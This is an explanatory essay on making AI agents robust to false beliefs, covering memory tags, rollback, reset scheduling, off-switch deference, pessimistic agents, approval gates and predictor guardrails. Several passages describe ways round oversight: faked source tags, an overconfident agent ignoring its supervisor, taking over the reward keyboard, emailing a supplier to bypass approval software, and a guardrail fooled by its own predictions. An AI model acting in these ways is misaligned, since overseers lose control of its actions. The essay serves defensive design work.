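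Tags are easily lost when software merges notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses the term *authority collapse* for a merged note that keeps a claim but loses the source information that should have limited what the agent could do with it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that this happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. Labelling each stored memory with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

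Kwon's results with tags were worse. Tagging a memory as unverified reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong approvals from 77% to 18%, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong approvals in all five models, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

The difference may arise because the labels in *When Memory Becomes Authority* specify which actions a memory may authorise, while Kwon's tag only gave the model more text to consider. If so, operators should have the surrounding software enforce a tag instead of relying on the model to follow it.

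Giving the agent a second source, a staff directory where it could look up Alice, worked best in Kwon's tests. With it, the three models he tested made no wrong approvals and referred nothing to a person. The directory was always right, which a real one might not be. The pump company could similarly use a quarantine, letting the agent record its suspicion about Northgate but not cancel anything until somebody had checked with the supplier. If Northgate really had failed, the company would lose a little time.

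People who want to mislead an agent can also fake a tag. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the cases the check would otherwise have caught. The software therefore has to record the source itself when a tool returns the text, rather than rely on any source given in the text.

If a summary combines trusted and untrusted messages and gets the lowest trust rating among them, a single web page can make the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately.

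Even an accurate tag doesn't show whether a claim is still true. Myakala and colleagues point out that finding something a user once said doesn't reveal whether they later took it back. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, after the facts changed, agents that only added memories did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents' accuracy up.

Tags also protect better against unreliable sources than against an agent's misreading of reliable ones. The insolvency notice was genuine, so it would have deserved a high rating even though the agent misread it. A useful tag would have to separate the text of the notice from what the agent inferred from it.

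### Rollback

A rollback removes everything after a chosen point, including anything useful the agent has learned since. Shah and Kathrotia report that rewinding the conversation alone failed to restore files and running programs, but that they could restore both by saving the system's state after each step that changed either one.

Traces can also remain on the server that runs the model. The *KV cache* holds temporary values that the model computes from the text. These values normally disappear with the text, but a server that keeps a session open may retain them after the software has deleted the messages. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open models in which leftover values changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted words were no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly on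 servers that keep sessions open.

A rollback can erase information that people need to keep. Suppose a manager approves one order of castings, the agent places it, and a rollback then deletes the agent's record of the order. The agent might use the same approval to order again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing each approval, and the number of times the agent has used it, somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

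The agent should also keep the reason for the rollback. In tests they describe, agents that simply tried again tended to repeat the same errors. *AgentRewind*, one of the systems they cite, restores an earlier state but passes on information from the failed attempt. The purchasing agent would need a record that the notice concerns a different Northgate.

Restoring a backup can't undo an email once someone has read it, but software can delay sending it. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, holding outgoing actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes. The pump company noticed its error on Tuesday, so a one-day delay on cancellations would have saved all three orders. Such a delay would be impractical for urgent messages.

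Operators also have to know how far back to go. This is easier if the software records which observation each note and action was based on, so that they can trace a budget increase back to the insolvency notice. Shah and Kathrotia built a system that does this and tested it on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. It identified the step where the trouble began in 98% of the faulty runs, compared with 17% for a log of tool calls alone. But they chose the faults themselves, so the system would probably do less well on problems nobody had anticipated.

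### Beliefs in the weights

None of these measures removes a belief that came from training, like the Pokémon agent's idea that a guard wanted tea. To remove one, developers would have to *edit* the weights, changing some of the numbers so that the model answers differently, or retrain the model on corrected examples.

Editing a model's weights is much less dependable than deleting a note. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls it "maximally irreversible and hard to audit", and warns that many edits can make a model lose other knowledge. A developer who has saved the old weights can restore them, but this also undoes every later change.

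An edit also has to correct related beliefs while leaving unrelated ones alone. Myakala and colleagues cite earlier research that found existing methods inadequate at both. For example, an edited model might say that the guard wants a drink from the vending machine but still plan a trip to find tea.

DeChant similarly concluded that the techniques available in early 2025 for removing information altogether were not consistently reliable. People could sometimes recover information that developers thought they had deleted, and an agent with internet access could look it up again.

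Retraining is slower and more expensive, and can change other behaviour. If the false belief came from a recent update, restoring the weights from before the update would remove it, along with everything else the model learned from that update. If the belief came from the original training, no earlier version of the model has the same abilities without it.

### How often to reset

Frequent resets remove false beliefs sooner but interrupt the work more often. To see how to balance the two, suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of adding a false belief that lasts until the next reset, and each reset uses up the equivalent of 10 steps because the agent has to write a handover note and its successor has to read it.

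Let n be the number of steps between resets, p the chance of a new false belief at each step, and C the cost of a reset. Let d be the cost of a step taken under a false belief, compared with a lost step. About n × p false beliefs form between two resets, and each affects n/2 steps on average. The combined loss per step of work is therefore about

C/n + d × p × n/2.

The first part falls as n increases and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

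n* = √(2C / (d × p)).

If a step under a false belief is simply wasted, d is 1 and the best interval is √(2 × 10 / 0.005), or about 63 steps. The combined loss is then about 0.32 steps per step worked. The exact interval doesn't matter much, since resetting every 40 or every 100 steps raises the loss only to 0.35.

If a step taken under a false belief does ten times as much harm as losing a step, perhaps because the agent cancels orders that people have to reinstate, the best interval falls to 20 steps. But the combined loss is then about one step for every step worked, so the agent achieves almost nothing. Better timing couldn't solve this, so the company would have to make false beliefs rarer or less harmful.

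The formula assumes that two false beliefs rarely form between the same two resets, so n × p has to be well below 1. In the first case n × p is 0.32, so the result is a little rough. Without this assumption, the best interval is about 71 steps, with a loss of about 0.30.

The formula also assumes that a reset removes every false belief. Suppose instead that each false belief has a chance f of being copied into the next handover note, and the same chance at every later reset. It then affects, on average,

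n/2 + n × (f + f² + f³ + …) = n × (1 + f) / (2 × (1 − f))

steps, and the best interval becomes

n* = √(2C × (1 − f) / (d × p × (1 + f))).

With d at 1, this gives:

| Chance of copying at each reset | Best interval | Combined loss per step worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63 steps | 0.32 |
| 20% | 52 steps | 0.39 |
| 50% | 37 steps | 0.55 |

The loss rises because false beliefs last longer. The best interval gets shorter because each new note is another chance to leave a false belief out. The approximation is less accurate in the last row, where more false beliefs overlap.

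The agent might copy some false beliefs every time, because in each session it treats the note as settled fact. If one in ten false beliefs is of this kind, each step has a 0.05% chance of adding one that lasts until somebody corrects the note itself. The chance of having at least one is 39% after 1,000 steps and 92% after 5,000, however often the operators reset the agent.

This interval accounts only for mistakes. Oberman's limit of 15 rounds was based on an oracle's incentive to build reliance, so an operator worried about both problems would have to use the shorter of the two. The operator would also need real values for p and f, and could estimate them by checking a sample of handover notes against outside records, counting the new false statements in each, and seeing how many reappear in the next.

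## Limiting the harm from a false belief that remains

Some false beliefs survive every reset, because the agent copies them into each handover note or because they come from training. The pump company can still limit the harm from such a belief. It can give the agent a reason to ask before acting, make it plan for the possibility that it is wrong, or restrict its most drastic actions. It could also replace the agent with a system that only makes predictions. All of these measures are harder when the false belief is about the safeguard itself, such as the belief that the person checking the agent's work is an impostor.

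### Why an agent would ask first

Suppose the purchasing agent is 90% sure that Northgate is bankrupt. Cancelling the orders would gain the company 10 (in thousands of dollars) if this is true and lose it 50 if it is false. If the agent cancels immediately, it expects to gain

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

If the agent asks a buyer who knows the truth, the buyer will approve the cancellation only if Northgate really is bankrupt. The agent then expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it does better by asking.

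Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version of this result. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the human and A(U) the probability that the human allows it. Compared with the better of acting and doing nothing, waiting gains the robot

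E[A(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the game, the robot is unsure what the human wants, but the same reasoning applies when the human knows a fact that the robot doesn't.

An extreme belief removes this motive. If the agent is certain that Northgate is bankrupt, it expects 10 whether it asks or not. Its reason to ask weakens as it approaches certainty. Asking is worth $500 to the agent at 99% confidence, but only five cents if it sees a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If each question costs $20 of the buyer's time, the agent will stop asking once it is more than 99.96% sure.

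A fallible buyer makes this worse. The table assumes that the buyer gives the wrong answer equally often whether or not Northgate is bankrupt.

| Agent's confidence that Northgate is bankrupt | Value of asking a buyer who is never wrong | Error rate above which the agent won't ask |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,000 | 36% |
| 99% | $500 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | $50 | 0.5% |
| 100% | $0 | 0% |

Sometimes a machine should ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is unjustifiably certain about Northgate would ignore an experienced buyer in the same way.

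Designers could stop the agent from ever becoming more than 99% sure of anything, but this has a drawback too. In simulations of the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than the evidence justified strengthened its motive to wait but reduced its value to the human, and the reduction was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

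### Asking without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the result depends on assumptions that real AI agents may not meet. One is that the agent values information. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own updating, and may then rationally refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may also refuse free information, because it could be misleading.

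Neth's other objection is that what people say may not match what they want. Suppose an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches what she wants. But she might misspeak or deceive herself. If the assistant thinks her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking.

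An agent can also value an answer without being willing to follow it. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. An operator who checks only whether an agent consults people could miss that their answers don't change what it does.

Neth accepts that the assistant is right to discount unreliable answers if its prior is reasonable. However, the off-switch argument was meant to protect people from mistakes designers build into an agent, and here it works only if the designers get the prior right. He also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously makes them maximise expected utility, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

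This kind of deference offers little protection when the false belief is about the person. If the purchasing agent thinks the buyer's answers are no better than a coin toss, it expects 2 from asking and 4 from cancelling immediately, even though it is only 90% sure about Northgate. Armstrong's Kennedy denier would have even less reason to listen during its conspiracy stage, because it would take an order to stop as more evidence of the conspiracy.

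### Planning for the worst plausible case

A cautious agent could instead choose the action that does best if the worst of several plausible explanations is true. Suppose the purchasing agent can also keep its orders with Northgate and buy a small reserve elsewhere, and this option is worth 3 whether or not Northgate is bankrupt.

| Action | If Northgate is bankrupt (90%) | If it is still trading (10%) | Average | Worst case |
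|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the orders | 10 | −50 | 4 | −50 |
| Keep them and buy a reserve | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the average result cancels the orders, while one that considers the worst case buys the reserve. The second agent gives up 7 in nine cases out of ten and avoids a loss of 50 in the tenth, which lowers its average result by 1.3 per decision.

An agent that took every imaginable disaster into account would never do anything. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore limit how many explanations it considers. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then chooses the plan π that maximises

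min V(π, ν), taken over the world-models ν in that set,

where V is the reward the plan would earn if ν were true. With β at 95%, the purchasing agent has to consider both possibilities, because the bankruptcy has a probability of only 90%. With β at 80%, it would consider only the bankruptcy and cancel the orders.

The same thing happens if the false belief becomes stronger. An agent that is 99% sure of the bankruptcy ignores the alternative when β is 95%. Raising β to 99.9% would make the agent consider the alternative again, but no value below 100% is high enough if the agent gives the alternative a probability of zero.

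Like BoMAI, this agent relies on a mentor less and less often and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option of its own has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to pick heads more often.

Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody told it that the event was bad. This holds with a probability of at least

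1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a variant of that model in which all reward stops forever once the event happens, and c is the prior probability of this variant divided by w. Until the event happens, the variant fits the evidence as well as the true model does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it under consideration. Causing the event has no value under the variant, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

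If β is 99.99%, w is 1% and c is 10%, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%. If w falls to 0.01%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Letting the mentor make the early decisions can help, since the agent gathers evidence for the true model before acting alone, but not if that model starts with a probability of zero. The agent also needs an impractical amount of computing power unless it considers only very simple models of the world, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

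The guarantee still holds under some false beliefs about the safeguards. An agent that wrongly thinks its mentor is incompetent will ask less often, but it must still hand over the decision when the worst-case value of every option is zero. If nobody has ever disabled the company's approval software, disabling it would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not do it. This assumes that the agent's models are detailed enough to represent that event. The mentor must also actually be trustworthy, because the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions.

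Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally that pessimism could stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether its reward depends on what its operators think or only on the number they type. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would consider both possibilities and leave the keyboard alone, because its operators would presumably be unhappy about losing it.

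### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Even an agent with sensible probabilities can behave strangely if it believes that an outcome matters enormously. Suppose the purchasing agent receives an email saying that a disaster will follow unless it stops the factory for a day. The agent gives this a probability of one in 10 billion. Stopping the factory costs 1 unit, and the disaster would cost a trillion. The agent expects to lose 100 units by ignoring the email, so it stops the factory. If the agent had been more sceptical, the sender could have got the same result by making up a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*.

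One solution is for the agent to ignore any outcome with a probability below a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. The agent then ignores the email. As with effective disbelief, it still knows the outcome is possible, so new evidence can raise the probability above the threshold.

This rule depends on how the agent counts outcomes. The agent would take a risk of one in 100,000 seriously, but if it divided this risk into 100 equally likely versions of the same accident, each would have a probability of one in 10 million and it would ignore them all. It would also ignore a one-in-10-million risk of an accident from each action, although after a million such actions the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. The designers would have to group similar outcomes and apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything the agent expects to do, which is difficult if the agent has no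 fixed end date.

Another solution is to *bound* the agent's utility, which caps how much gain or loss any outcome can count for. If the maximum loss is a million units, the threat in the email carries an expected loss of at most a ten-thousandth of a unit, and the factory stays open. But with a simple cut-off, the agent would treat losses of a million units and a billion units as equally bad, so it would not give up anything to reduce the larger loss to the smaller one.

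Both methods are designed for tiny probabilities of huge losses. They help much less when the agent is almost certain of something false, and a threshold can make that mistake more dangerous. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in 10 million to being wrong about Northgate, and being wrong would lose a billion units. The expected loss of 100 is enough to stop it from cancelling the orders for a gain of 10. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores the chance that it is wrong and cancels them.

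The same difference matters for beliefs about safeguards. If someone tells the agent there is a tiny chance its supervisor will destroy the world, either a threshold or a bound can stop it from disobeying the supervisor for that reason. If the agent is certain the supervisor will destroy the world, a threshold does nothing, and a bound only limits how much the agent would sacrifice to prevent it.

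### Approval and delay

The safeguards so far all work through the agent's own reasoning, but the company can also use software to hold certain actions until a person approves them. The agent then can't cancel an order through the purchasing system just because it is certain it should. Approval matters most for irreversible actions. Neth imagines an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, turning the sky permanently orange, which rolling back the AI afterward would not undo.

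The software should require approval for certain types of action, such as cancellations, large payments and deletions. If the agent decides which actions need approval, its false beliefs can affect the decision. For example, it might call a cancellation reversible because it wrongly believes that Northgate would accept the order again later. The company also has to look for harmful omissions. If an order lapses unless the agent confirms it by Friday, the agent can lose the order by doing nothing, and approval software that only checks actions won't detect this.

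An approver who relies on the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. "Cancel because the supplier is insolvent" sounds reasonable, so the approver should also see the notice and both firms' company numbers. If an approver catches 80% of the mistaken cancellations they check, but trusts the agent enough to approve half of its requests without checking, they will catch only 40% overall. A limit on the agent's influence over the approver, like Oberman's cap, would address that loss if somebody could enforce it.

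A delay also gives other people time to notice a mistake. Suppose 2% of cancellations are mistakes that cost $50,000 each, people notice half of the remaining mistakes every day, and each day of delay costs $100 per cancellation. The expected cost of a delay of D days is

1,000 × (1/2)^D + 100 × D dollars.

This is $1,000 without a delay, $425 with a three-day delay and about $708 with a week's delay. But a delay helps the company only if somebody can discover the mistake. In the Northgate case, a colleague discovered it by speaking to the supplier. If everyone had relied on the agent's emails, a longer delay would only have cost more.

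The approval software checks its own records, so it still works if the agent wrongly believes that somebody has approved its request. It also works if the agent believes that the approver is an impostor, as long as the agent has no other way to act. But if the agent can email Northgate directly, it can cancel the orders without using the purchasing system. An agent that is certain it is right has a reason to look for such a route whenever it expects a refusal, so the company has to put every route it can find behind the same check.

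### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system that has no goals for a false belief to distort. This system, called *Scientist AI*, estimates probabilities and doesn't try to bring anything about. The paper suggests using it for research and as a *guardrail* that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

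It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that fit well and are simple. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is right. Ideally, it averages the predictions of all the theories:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories T of P(T | data) × P(answer | question, T).

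Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well. One gives a 60% chance that cancelling the orders will stop the factory, and the other gives 0%. The Scientist AI should put the risk at 30%, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would put it at zero.

The system answers each question with a fresh instance that has no memory of earlier questions, so Ord's reset after every answer is part of the design. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their system has no goals, and its only action is to output a probability.

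A predictor can still be wrong, and people can still act on its mistakes. Repeating a question won't reveal an error, because the predictor will give the same answer. Training may also fail to find the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which shows your altitude but not where the other peaks are.

The preference for simple theories could also cause mistakes. Each additional bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability, which Bengio and colleagues count as a protection against theories with a hidden agenda. But a true theory that needs 30 more bits than a false one would start out about a billion times less likely, so the predictor might need a lot of evidence before it favored the true one.

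The design is more careful about impossible assumptions. People can ask the Scientist AI what would happen if its output were deleted immediately, much like the assumption behind a counterfactual oracle. But a conditional probability is a fraction:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

If the predictor assigns zero probability to the assumption X, the probability of any answer given X is zero divided by zero, and training can't favour one answer over another. A hidden process could then select whichever answer furthered its goal.

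Very unlikely assumptions are risky too, because small errors in the probabilities change the answer more. If X has a probability of one in a billion, and X and Y together have a probability of 0.2 in a billion, then the probability of Y given X is 20%. Overestimating the probability of X and Y together by 0.5 in a billion would raise that to 70%. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or fall below a small probability threshold, and to be able to refer difficult cases to people.

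### Turning a predictor back into an agent

Anyone could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do. The pump company could write a program that asks the predictor each morning which order an agent would place to keep the factory supplied. The program would place the order, save the result and include it in the next question. The predictor would still retain nothing between questions, but the false belief about Northgate could return through the program's records.

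Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They propose using another instance of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that laws and international agreements are also needed.

Later work makes a more formal case for the predictor but doesn't remove the objection. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, argues that a system trained in the right way can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains two parts of this training. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", which would help with a misleading email about Northgate. Training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to influence people.

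LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this research, says that the argument is about hidden goals and depends on assumptions. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build from the predictor, and building such agents is one of LawZero's current research directions. Misreading an insolvency notice is an honest mistake, so the argument would not rule it out. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which would give the pump company a chance to catch such a mistake before acting on it.

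A second instance of the predictor may lack that independence when it checks the first. Both would have the same weights, so they could make the same mistake about Northgate, much as Claudius and its chief executive shared blind spots in Anthropic's shop. A staff member who phoned the supplier would be a better check than a second instance.

A false belief about the guardrail could also lead the guardrail to approve a dangerous action. Suppose an action has a 40% chance of causing harm if the agent carries it out. The guardrail allows the action if the predictor's estimate of the probability of harm is below 1%. But the predictor assigns a 99% probability to the guardrail blocking the action, so it estimates the probability of harm at 0.4%, and the guardrail allows the action.

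The software should instead query the predictor for the probability of harm if nothing blocks the action. The predictor would then output 40%. If the predictor assigned a 100% probability to the software blocking the action, the query would depend on a condition with zero probability. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, the guardrail would reject that query, and a person could then decide.
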